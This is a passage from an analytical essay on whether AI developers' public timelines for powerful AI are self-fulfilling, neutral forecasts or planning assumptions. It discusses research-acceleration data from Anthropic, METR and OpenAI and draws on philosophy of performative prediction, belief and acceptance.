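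METR's visit is good evidence of inside knowledge. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise hadn't accelerated. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to believe. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% in 2026.

Anthropic also knew more than it told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report the company wrote in August. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research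 group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

But this knowledge dates from 2026, and in March 2025 nobody at Anthropic could have seen an acceleration that began in October. Redwood also knew of only two people at the company, Amodei and Jack Clark, whose timelines were as short as the official one, though it thought many of their colleagues had timelines only slightly longer. If people who saw the same data mostly gave later dates, the data alone can't explain the prediction.

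A loosened definition could make a large difference. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, writes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. She counts AI research as fully automated if firing all of a company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. A much weaker milestone is AI making any progress at all without people. A company could truthfully announce at either point that AI was doing research by itself. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, which leaves more room for judgement.

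There is little sign so far that Anthropic is loosening its criteria for saying it has reached a milestone. Anthropic meets its safety threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. It told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In these cases Anthropic was slower than outsiders to say it had reached a milestone, but it may be less cautious about milestones that sound like achievements rather than dangers.

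### Whether the acceleration came first

Much of the acceleration began before Anthropic made its prediction in March 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's data on task length show a smaller acceleration, of about 40%, in October 2024. The April change also came six months before Amodei first wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

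The likely cause was the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which developers train with much more reinforcement learning. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that these models were improving two to three times as fast as others on three combined measures, though a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Anyone who noticed this in early 2025 and assumed it would last could have made good forecasts without inside information from a laboratory. Todd says he went wrong because he wasn't sure the faster trend would continue, so he often forecast a point halfway between it and the old trend. His forecasts became more accurate once he corrected this at the end of 2025.

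Spending gives little support to self-fulfilment either. Growth in new computing capacity had already slowed by the time Anthropic wrote to the White House, and it did not return to its earlier rate. Revenue offers another explanation for the spending on new chips, since much of the money could have come from customers. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

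These comparisons apply only to particular statements, because AI leaders had been making bold predictions for years. Some of the investors who funded the first reasoning models had heard that AGI was coming. Anthropic's letter can't have caused the acceleration of April 2024, but a decade of similar talk could have contributed to it.

The later acceleration, which began in October 2025, did come after the letter. But METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration's first few months, and that AI's own contribution to research matters most now. Investors in March 2025 could have helped pay for either, but so could customers.

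### Bold and cautious companies

Google DeepMind has generally given later dates than Anthropic, and its rate of progress seems to have changed less. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. METR's estimate for Anthropic also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models.

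We would expect this pattern if bold predictions fulfilled themselves, but it has several other possible explanations. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Google's position also seems to have changed quickly. In late November, The News International quoted DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

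Faster progress could also lead to earlier forecasts, rather than the other way around. If a company's models are especially good at writing code, its own research will speed up sooner, and its leaders will give earlier dates. Comparing a few companies can't distinguish this from self-fulfilment.

Public predictions also don't easily explain differences between companies, since many investors buy shares across the whole industry and rivals can read one another's announcements. Anthropic's forecast might have helped Google raise money too. It more likely affected Anthropic through the company's own plans. If its leaders expected AI to automate research soon, they had reason to build the tools for it early. They would have had the same reason if they had kept the forecast secret, so the effect would come from believing the prediction rather than publishing it.

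### Compute and algorithms

Public predictions can attract money, which pays for chips and researchers. If these predictions are an important cause of AI progress, those resources should explain a good part of the gains. Anthropic forecast five-gigawatt training runs by 2027.

Progress so far has needed much less compute than a five-gigawatt cluster would provide. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had been the main source of recent gains. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the efficiency of recent chips, a five-gigawatt cluster could perform roughly a hundred times as many in three months. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic's capability forecast has therefore come closer to being right than one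 would expect if progress depended simply on ever larger training runs.

But developers also use compute to find better algorithms, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, builds an argument on this. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more. Tadepalli uses a model in which

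progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labour includes the work that AI does. If both inputs double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by 46%. So if Anthropic doubled its research compute to keep up with a doubling in labour, AI would be responsible for less than half of the increase, compared with METR's rough guess of 80%. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the real share depends on how much the company actually bought.

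Algorithms and compute are also hard to separate because many past algorithmic improvements help more as developers use more compute, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains. An idea that looks minor in a small experiment can be very valuable in a large training run, and any division of credit between the idea and the chips is then arbitrary. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold per year in 2023–2025, and contrasts this with an older finding of about threefold per year.

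### How large the effect could be

Tadepalli's equation gives a rough idea of how much a self-fulfilling effect could matter. If developers' public timelines had given Anthropic 10% more research compute throughout the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026, its progress would have been about 4% faster and its current models would have arrived around four weeks earlier. If timelines had also given it 10% more labour, the models would have arrived about two months earlier. With no extra labour, 50% more compute would have brought them forward by about four months, and doubling its compute would have brought them forward by a little under eight.

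The 10% is an assumption, and a generous one for a single letter to the White House. In the example's terms, I would be surprised if that letter alone had an effect of more than a few weeks.

Since March 2025, developers' timelines could plausibly have collectively brought today's models forward by a few months. Larger effects over a longer period are harder to rule out, because in 2023 Anthropic spent far more on compute than it earned and depended on investors who believed in future models.

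Such a head start doesn't necessarily grow, even though AI now speeds up research. If the pace of progress depends only on how capable the current models are, reaching one level four weeks sooner means reaching every later level four weeks sooner too. In that case, the lead would grow only if the extra money continued.

Nobody can replace the assumed percentages with measurements, because there is no comparable world in which developers published no forecasts. The leading companies made similar predictions at about the same time, so no laboratory worked in an industry without such predictions. Even an investor who bought shares after using Claude and reading Amodei's essays might not know which had persuaded them more.

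Anthropic's own decisions are now making its prediction harder to assess. The company has delayed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks because of the risks, and it wants other developers to slow down too. If powerful AI arrives in the autumn of 2027, the forecast may simply have been too early, or Anthropic may have judged the technology correctly but missed the date because it acted on its own warning.

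## Whether a public timeline can be a neutral forecast

Anthropic can help its forecast of powerful AI come true by working faster, or help it fail by slowing down. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse can do neither. Sarma and colleagues tell decision-makers that AGI forecasts "are not neutral observations of an external reality", because optimistic ones attract money and talent while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Whether this means that a developer's timeline can't be a neutral forecast depends on what "neutral" means:

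- A forecast is neutral in effect if publishing it doesn't change the outcome.
- It is neutral in content if the evidence alone settles what it says. A competent forecaster who hoped for a different outcome would then say the same thing.
- It is neutral in source if the speaker has no stake in whether people believe it.

A forecast can be neutral in some of these ways and not in others. A company that sells eclipse tours has a stake in the eclipse, but it can't influence the date, and the evidence is enough to determine it. A retired engineer who guesses over dinner that AGI will arrive in 2031 has no stake or influence, but the evidence isn't enough to determine when AGI will arrive.

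Every leading developer has a stake in the timeline it publishes. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises about AGI help companies raise money and steer regulation, and points out that Altman is a venture capitalist. But a stake doesn't make a forecast wrong, and company leaders have recently forecast AI progress better than superforecasters, who had less to gain. Developers' interests also don't all favour early dates, since a date that excites investors may also lead governments to regulate. A developer's stake is a good reason to check its forecast, but the check has to examine the forecast's content.

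### The argument from feedback

The simplest argument against neutrality has two premises:

1. Announcing a timeline changes the chance of what it predicts.
2. A neutral forecast does not change the chance of what it predicts.
3. So the announced timeline is not a neutral forecast.

The first premise is probably true of developers' timelines, though the effect may be small. The second is true by definition if "neutral" means neutral in effect, but then the conclusion only repeats that the announcement has an effect. Critics usually want the stronger conclusion that the timeline is biased or that nobody should treat it as evidence. That would require the second premise to be true when "neutral" means neutral in content, and it is false in that sense.

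Inflation forecasts are a counterexample. Firms that expect prices to rise quickly raise their own, and workers ask for higher wages, so expecting inflation helps to cause it. Suppose inflation is always 1% plus half the rate that people expect. If people expect 4%, inflation will be 3%. A central bank that everyone believes then forecasts 2%, and inflation is 2%. The forecast has lowered inflation by one percentage point, but it was correct. No other forecast would have been correct. If the bank had forecast 3%, for example, inflation would have been 2.5%. Anyone who understood this economy would have chosen 2%, whether or not they wanted low inflation.

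Real central banks are more complicated because they also set interest rates, so their forecasts partly reveal what they intend to do. In *Performative Paternalism*, Ortmann (2025) draws on the philosopher Donal Khosrowi to suggest that central banks may have a duty to make predictions that steady people's expectations. Ortmann also mentions Mario Draghi, who as president of the European Central Bank promised in 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, and became famous for supposedly saving it with that speech. The speech was closer to a promise than a forecast. AI developers' timelines also mix promises with forecasts, but no government has given AI companies a mandate to influence when powerful AI arrives, while central banks have a public mandate to influence inflation.

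### Forecasts of an epidemic

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published a model of how Covid-19 might spread in Britain and the United States. One graph showed that patients would need far more critical care beds than were available, even if the government took moderate measures. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White et al., 2021) describes how the model may have changed the epidemic itself. The British government's scientific advisers discussed the model on the day it was published. They had been offering ministers a range of measures, but two days later they said that schools had to close immediately. The government changed its strategy as soon as the report came out, and within days it had adopted almost everything the team recommended.

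The model may also have affected the public directly. People in many places reduced contact with others before governments told them to, and some had probably seen the projections in the news. But they could have been reacting to the number of cases instead, so this effect is more speculative.

The model's reference scenario described what would happen without the stronger measures that the government went on to take. Critics later called the model too pessimistic because there were fewer infections and deaths than in that scenario. Van Basshuysen and colleagues distinguish a prediction of what will happen from a projection of what would happen under stated conditions. The Imperial team had published projections for several combinations of policies. The model changed the policy and therefore which projection came closest to reality, but this didn't make the other projections wrong.

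The model did have a weakness related to its influence, in that leaving out people's spontaneous reactions made some of its assumptions about social contact less accurate. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think that scepticism about the Imperial projections, which appeared to have failed, may have contributed to the British government's reluctance to order the short lockdown its advisers were calling for in autumn 2020.

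Influence alone therefore doesn't make a forecast biased or false. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that influence is a problem when it is out of proportion to the quality of the evidence. A prediction's influence depends on how many people hear it, whether they accept it and how much it matters to them. One of his examples is a 2010 paper in which the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff linked public debt above 90% of GDP to negative growth. Governments used the paper to justify spending cuts, and similar results from other economists added to its influence. In 2013 Thomas Herndon and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and several flaws in its method.

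AI timelines could gain influence in the same way, because companies that give similar dates seem to confirm one another. But Sarma and colleagues warn that AI laboratories and forecasters share social networks and incentives, and so may make the same mistakes. By van Basshuysen's standard, the best criticism of Anthropic's 2025 forecast, even if powerful AI arrives when predicted, is that the company asked the government to act on it without defining powerful AI precisely or giving a probability.

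### When more than one forecast would be right

In the nineteenth century, the philosopher William James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a dangerous leap. The climber has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. Confidence would steady him and he would land safely, while doubt would make him hesitate, jump in despair and fall. Either belief would turn out to be right, and James thought the climber would be foolish not to choose the one that saves his life.

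The philosopher Hilary Greaves has a more precise version, in which a man's chance of clearing a chasm equals his confidence that he will. If he is 30% confident, his chance is 30%. Every level of confidence is therefore correct as a probability, but some predict the result more accurately than others. The average squared error is 0.25 if he is 50% confident, 0.09 if he is 90% confident, and zero if he is certain of either success or failure. He therefore can't choose between those two certainties by aiming for accuracy.

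The developer in the earlier example, which could correctly announce either 2029 or 2035, is in the same position. Even if it knew everything about chips, algorithms and investors, it would have to choose between the dates partly for some other reason, such as a wish for investment or a worry about safety, and its choice would also determine when powerful AI arrives. The central bank could defend its forecast by showing that only 2% would have been correct, but the developer cannot defend either date that way. The existence of more than one correct forecast is therefore a much stronger objection to neutrality than the argument from feedback.

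The developer could reply that it will announce the date that would have come about without an announcement. If investors already expect powerful AI in 2035, announcing 2035 is correct and changes nothing. This rule seems a reasonable default, but its aim is to leave other people's decisions alone, and evidence about AI can't show that the developer should follow it. The rule also gives little guidance if investors are undecided and rival companies are already announcing dates.

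A developer that publishes no timeline may still influence events. Ortmann argues that once a prediction is affecting the world, scientists can repeat it, replace it or say nothing, and each option affects what happens next. In his example, experts describe climate change as a problem in which every country does best by continuing to pollute, and governments may believe them and continue. Ortmann thinks scientists may then prefer a more hopeful model, partly because of its effects, if the evidence doesn't settle which model is right. For AI developers, this shows at most that somebody has to choose, not that the choice should belong to a company that makes money from one of the answers.

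### When the objection fails

The dates 2029 and 2035 can both be correct only if people react so strongly that announcing 2035 instead of 2029 delays the arrival by six years. By comparison, all the developers' timelines since March 2025 have plausibly brought today's models forward by a few months. If a one-year change in the announced date always moves the arrival by less than a year, only one date can be correct. Evidence could then in principle identify that date, although in practice nobody knows the strength of the reaction well enough to calculate the date.

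A belief can also affect its own truth when only one level of confidence would be accurate. In another of Greaves's cases, a woman's boss dislikes confident people, so her chance of promotion is 100% minus her confidence that she will get it. If she is 80% confident, her chance is 20%. Her confidence matches her chance only at 50%. A warning that leads people to slow AI down resembles this case more than the leap case. It may well be hard to get right, but the forecaster can't choose among several forecasts that would each prove accurate.

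The objection is stronger for predictions about rivals, because a small change in belief can lead to a different decision. If each of two laboratories would sprint only when it thought the other probably would, a sufficiently trusted person could make either "there will be a race" or "there will be no race" come true by saying it. The same may apply to two governments. When a developer tells officials that China is racing to AGI, the wording may therefore affect what happens more than the predicted year does.

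Even where a developer's forecast has no effect on the outcome, uncertainty leaves the developer some choice about which date to publish. If the evidence is compatible with any year from 2027 to 2035, it doesn't determine a company's choice to put 2027 in its headline. The company could come closer to neutrality by publishing the whole range with probabilities.

### The ethics of influential models

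Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare epidemic models to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he goes on smoking, drinking and avoiding exercise. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody thinks less of the doctor. They conclude that people should judge a model by the good or harm it does as well as by its accuracy, but only in hindsight. They argue that scientists should not build or choose a model because of the behaviour they hope it will cause, which they call "wishful modelling".

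In *Austinian model evaluation* (2023), Van Basshuysen argues that changing the world can be a legitimate purpose of a model, as when economists design a market. The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard argued in 2022 that it never is, because scientists would be putting their own values in place of the public's. Ortmann thinks both sides misidentify what can make this wrong. The doctor is looking ahead when she warns her patient, and economists who design an auction for a government intend it to have certain results. Neither does anything wrong, because they are open about what they are doing and have permission to do it. On this view, a developer that openly campaigns for more power stations behaves better than one that picks an early date for the same purpose and calls it a forecast.

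Khosrowi proposes a test he calls orthogonality, which requires that modellers' choices stay the same if they change their minds about which outcomes are desirable. The test is weak in Amodei's case because an early date can help persuade both investors to pay for chips and governments to pass safety laws. He predicted rapid progress both when he thought a pause made little sense and after he began calling for a slower pace, but this is only weak evidence that his forecasts are neutral. Ortmann also objects that forecasters who ignore effects they can foresee are making a value judgement of their own.

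*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* describes a similar choice between judging predictions by their accuracy and judging them by their likely consequences. Judging a developer's timeline mainly by its consequences would be risky, because the developer could then justify almost any date that it believed would do good. But judging by accuracy has a problem too, because a person can sometimes make her beliefs more accurate overall by believing something plainly false. Greaves imagines a woman who can see a child playing in a garden, while ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she believes her eyes, each of the ten will toss a coin to decide whether to come out. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, as she can confidently predict. The false belief would give her a squared error of 1, compared with a total of 2.5 for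 the ten uncertain predictions she would otherwise have to make.

A developer might improve its record in a similar way. It could exaggerate what its current model can do, attract more investment as a result, and use the money to make its next ten forecasts come true. Ten of its eleven statements would then be accurate, but that record would not show that each statement was based on the evidence.

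Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, respond to Greaves by separating states of belief from acts that change what someone believes. A belief should fit the world, so the woman should believe the child she sees is there, even if making herself believe otherwise would improve her overall accuracy. This distinction is useful for timelines because an announcement is an act. A developer's forecast should follow the evidence, but the developer can reasonably consider the consequences when deciding whether and when to publish it and what explanation to include.

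### Conditional forecasts

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment or diplomatic agreements. A developer might forecast powerful AI in 2029 if compute keeps growing at the present rate, in 2032 if compute stops growing, and in 2033 if governments also require long waits between models. This would help an official more than a single date because it shows what a policy might achieve. If governments then required the waits and powerful AI did not arrive in 2029, that would not show that the 2029 forecast was wrong.

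Publishing a conditional forecast can change the relationship it describes. Ortmann imagines an economist who correctly says that a bank will face a run if 10% of its customers withdraw their money. The statement makes customers nervous, and now withdrawals by 5% are enough to cause one. Suppose a developer says that powerful AI will arrive in 2029 if investors provide $500 billion. If investors rush to provide it and bid up the price of chips, $500 billion will buy less compute than the developer assumed, and the forecast will be wrong even though its condition was met.

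Conditional forecasts can also work as advertisements, since an investor may read one as an offer. People tend to forget the conditions, as critics of the Imperial model did. Anyone who has to plan also needs to know how likely each condition is, and a developer that supplies those probabilities has in effect published an unconditional forecast, with the same effects.

A developer could publish both the date it would expect if nobody reacted to its announcement and the date it expects given people's reactions. The difference would be its estimate of the announcement's effect. Van Basshuysen and colleagues favour models that include their own effects in this way, though Ortmann notes that building them may sometimes be impossible in practice, for instance if the data are lacking. A developer's estimate would be rough, but readers could still learn from it whether the company expected its announcement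 to shift the date by weeks or by years.

### Disclosing interests

Readers can judge a forecast better if they know who paid for it. Sarma and colleagues describe the dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI had funded its development and could see most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Sarma and colleagues call for clearer disclosure of funding and institutional ties.

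Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers most when they don't already know about it. Most readers know that Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI, but that doesn't tell them whether to add six months or six years to the companies' dates. Disclosure also doesn't stop a timeline from affecting investment.

It would be more useful for developers to disclose whether a date is a forecast or a target, what probability they give it, and how far their own staff agree. If Anthropic had published a survey of its researchers with the forecast, the White House could have seen whether the date was typical of their views. Staff have a stake too, often through shares, but their disagreements would at least show how much the evidence left uncertain.

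### Independent forecasters

Sarma and colleagues say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They want universities, governments and other institutions to test the assumptions behind influential models and compare the results with what happens. Timelines would then come from more neutral sources, and their content would probably be more neutral too, because outsiders could catch errors that a company did not want to find.

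Independence from AI companies wouldn't make forecasts neutral in effect. *AI 2027* came from outside the leading companies and still influenced the debate, perhaps more than it would have if readers had taken it for marketing. Independent forecasters can also have their own interests, since some invest in AI and others have built their reputations on a particular view of it. Complete independence has also become hard to achieve. For example, models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of Sarma and colleagues' report, while people directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text.

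Outsiders also know less unless a company gives them access, as Anthropic did with METR, and even then the company may decide which findings the public can read. Independence doesn't guarantee skill either. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. Outside forecasters would be most valuable if the law guaranteed them access to the companies' data and several groups worked separately, which would make a shared mistake less likely.

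### Measurements in place of dates

Developers could also report what their systems can do now instead of publishing dates. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments agree in advance on results that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Officials could act on such a result without believing anyone's timeline. Publishing a measurement also can't change whether it is true, because it describes something that has already happened.

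A measurement can still influence what happens next. OpenAI's perplexity figures showed rivals how close they were, and investors may find a steep curve more persuasive than a date. Companies can also try to raise a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a broad test of expert knowledge, in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023. Since then, leading models' scores have mostly been too similar for the test to separate them well, and Sarma and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this comes from training towards the test. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a Llama 4 model in a public ranking, and it differed substantially from the version people could download.

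Measurements would also come too late for some decisions. A government that waits until AI has automated half of AI research may have only months to write a law, and a power company needs years to build a plant. Somebody has to use the measurements to forecast a date. If developers published only the measurements, outside forecasters could do this and debate their forecasts publicly, and developers would lose some of their power to choose the year everyone else plans around.

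## Whether a public timeline can be only a planning assumption

A developer that no longer claims to be neutral can still say that it meant its timeline only as a planning assumption, not a forecast, and that anyone who built a data centre or wrote a law because of it misunderstood. It is often sensible to plan for something you doubt will happen, and a family that packs umbrellas for a picnic hasn't predicted rain. But the family hasn't announced rain to the whole town, whereas a developer's public timeline reaches investors, rivals and governments.

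### Acceptance and belief

The philosophers Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, and Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, both described this way of using a proposition and called it "acceptance". As Alston explains Cohen's version in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, someone who believes a proposition tends to feel that it is true when they think about it, while someone who accepts it has a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true to them.

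People can't simply choose their beliefs the way they can choose what to accept. *Acceptance without Belief* (Mosterín 2002) compares believing to being in love and accepting to getting married. Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should express belief or acceptance. A juror might believe that the defendant did it and still vote to acquit, because the prosecution hasn't proved it and the court's rules require jurors to presume innocence until it does.

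In Bratman's main example, someone planning a large building project has only a range of possible costs from each contractor. To decide whether they can afford to do all the work at once, they assume every bill will come in at the top of its range. If you offered them a bet on the total, they would name a lower figure. They use the high figure only for the budgeting decision, so they aren't pretending or deceiving themselves.

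Bratman thought people could have several good reasons to accept what they don't believe. One kind of error may be worse than another, as in the building project. A shared assumption can help people work together, and a simple one can reduce the thinking needed. Sometimes people can't plan without an assumption. A soldier who doubts he will survive the day must still assume he will when he plans his patrol. Similarly, an AI safety team that doubts it has two years left must assume it does before it can plan a two-year project.

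In Mosterín's example, the engineer who designs a toll bridge assumes more traffic than anyone expects, so that the bridge won't collapse, while the financial manager assumes less traffic than anyone expects, so that the bridge won't go bankrupt. The same person could do both jobs and make both assumptions. A cautious AI developer would likewise assume that powerful AI will arrive early when it decides how much safety testing to do, and late when it decides how much money to borrow.

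### The case for assuming early arrival

Suppose a developer must decide this year whether to hire security staff and test ways to oversee more capable models, in case powerful AI arrives early. Its losses, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

| | AI arrives early | AI arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't prepare | 14 | 0 |
| The developer prepares | 4 | 1 |

The developer thinks early arrival is only 15% likely. Its average loss if it doesn't prepare is

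0.15 × 14 = 2.10,

and its average loss if it does is

0.15 × 4 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.45.

The developer should therefore prepare, even though the preparation will probably prove unnecessary. If p is the chance of early arrival, preparing is better whenever 14p > 4p + (1 − p), or p > 1/11, so a developer that is 90% sure AI won't arrive early still has good reason to act as if it will.

This is a strong argument, and nobody should accuse a company of dishonesty for following it. It would also explain how a company could officially adopt a short timeline when most of its staff expect a later date. Being unprepared for an event can do great harm, but that doesn't make the event more likely. Lynch (2022) makes a related point in *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*. The theory is that people demand more evidence for a belief when being wrong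 would harm them more. Lynch thinks it probably describes what people accept rather than what they believe.

In *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, Paglieri doubts that such cases need a separate attitude of acceptance. The person with the building project believes that very high costs are unlikely but possible, and badly wants to avoid financial trouble. That is enough to explain the caution. The developer's calculation supports Paglieri's view, because it uses only the 15% and the four losses and doesn't assume that AI will arrive early. The developer could publish those inputs instead of a date.

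A single date is still somewhat useful to a large organisation, because hundreds of people can't each work out expected losses before every decision, and their work fits together better if they all plan for the same year. But this is a reason to circulate the date inside the company, where people can ask what it is for.

### The cost of announcing it

Now suppose that the developer announces its assumption. Investors put in more money, rivals hurry, and the chance of early arrival rises from 15% to 25%. The developer's average loss if it prepares becomes

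0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75.

Preparing privately would have saved the developer 0.65 compared with doing nothing. Preparing publicly saves 0.35, so the announcement removes nearly half of the gain. If the developer could have prepared without announcing, the right comparison is with private preparation, even though preparing and announcing is still better than doing neither. If the announcement raised the chance above about 37%, the developer would be worse off than if it had done nothing.

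Publicity might also reduce a prepared developer's loss from early arrival below 4, by leading governments to require safety tests or other companies to share the work. The announcement would do more good than harm if it cut that loss below 2.8.

The effect on outsiders could be larger. Suppose they face the same losses as the developer and none had planned to prepare, so their average loss is 2.10. After the announcement, the average loss is 1.75 for those who prepare and 3.50 for those who don't. Outsiders as a whole are better off only if more than 80% of them prepare, and few public warnings get that many people to prepare.

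That figure depends on the announcement having a large effect. Ten percentage points is a large rise for one company's statement to cause, given that all the developers' timelines since March 2025 have plausibly brought today's models forward by only a few months. If the chance rose from 15% to 16%, outsiders would be better off on average as long as about a fifth of them prepared. The case for announcing is therefore good when the statement hardly affects the date and many people who hear it will use it to prepare.

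The example also assumes that preparing doesn't itself make early arrival more likely. This is true of a hospital that adds beds before winter, and roughly true of a company that hires people to test its models. It is false of a company that prepares by ordering more chips to avoid falling behind, because the chips raise the chance of early arrival whether or not the company says anything in public. The precautionary argument is therefore good for safety work but much weaker for buying compute.

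### How outsiders hear the statement

Suppose a newspaper prints the bridge engineer's traffic figure, and a woman who reads it opens a petrol station beside the approach road. The engineer had a practical reason to assume such a high figure when deciding how much steel to use. That reason doesn't apply to her petrol sales, for which the figure is far too high. She took it as testimony, believing it because an expert had apparently told her it was true.

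Chan's *Belief, Assertion and Moore's Paradox* describes a widely held view, associated with the philosopher Paul Grice, that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. This would explain why it is odd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it." Investors who hear "powerful AI will arrive in 2028" from the head of an AI company will understandably think the speaker believes it and has evidence for it.

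Schiller's theory of assertion in *Directing Thought* seems more favorable to the company. It holds that people who assert something signal that others can rely on them to act as though it is true, and try to make their hearers reliable in the same way. A company could then sincerely assert a planning date it doesn't believe. But it would also be encouraging its hearers to plan for that date, which is what critics of public timelines worry about.

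The practical reasons behind a company's assumption may also have nothing to do with caution. *Bratman on institutional agency* (Brown, 2025) discusses Bratman's later view that an institution accepts whatever propositions its procedures favour. These acceptances often aren't beliefs, because practical interests can shape them. An oil company's profits might affect what it accepts about climate change. A developer that calls its timeline a planning assumption therefore gives outsiders a reason to trust the date less, since it admits that something other than evidence may have influenced it. The developer can't then use the same date as evidence when it asks a government for power stations or export controls.

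Outsiders can discount what they hear only if they know roughly how much to discount. In the example, someone who knew all four losses could infer from the developer's preparations that it put the chance of early arrival above 9%, but someone who didn't know them couldn't tell whether the developer thought early arrival was 10% or 90% likely. An investor who took the assumption to mean "more likely than not" would take the developer's estimate to be more than three times its real value of 15%.

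A company can easily mark an assumption as an assumption by saying "We're planning for 2028, but we don't expect it." This would help a good deal, but only for as long as the company sticks to that wording, and news coverage may drop it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported OpenAI's two dates as goals and quoted Altman's admission that the company might totally fail to meet them. TechCrunch ran the story under the headline *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025). OpenAI didn't write that headline, but a year later Altman himself told developers that the company had "predicted" the research intern.

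The most persuasive reply is that some outsiders, such as power companies and governments, have to know the plan. But a power company can plan from an order for electricity, without a date for powerful AI. Governments do need to hear developers' concerns about capabilities that could do great harm, but they also need to know how likely those capabilities are by a given date. A 15% chance of powerful AI by 2028 might justify a new testing institute, but an official who thought 2028 was the expected date might decide that the country had to win a race.

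This reply therefore supports telling particular people the plan, the probability and the reasons for it. Several organisations can even plan around the same assumption if they all know it is an assumption. The engineers who used the chip roadmaps, for example, knew they were working to a schedule.

### OpenAI's dated goals

The dates that OpenAI gave in October 2025 are the best real test of the defence, because the first of them, September 2026 for an automated research intern, has passed. OpenAI planned around these dates. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the automated researcher had become the company's "North Star" and that OpenAI was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of how models work internally).

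But OpenAI wasn't planning around the dates as a precaution. It was trying to build the systems it had named, whereas a hospital that prepares for a bad winter would rather not have one. OpenAI's finances also suggest that its leaders believed in fast progress rather than merely assumed it. A company that assumed fast progress only for safety's sake would, like the manager of the toll bridge, assume slower progress when deciding what it could afford. Altman instead justified OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of compute commitments by the growth he foresaw. He may have been knowingly taking a large risk, but he wasn't being cautious in Mosterín's sense.

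OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal, and published data on how its researchers used AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day a person worked, whereas before June their total running time had been less than the researchers' working time. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although researchers had much more compute.

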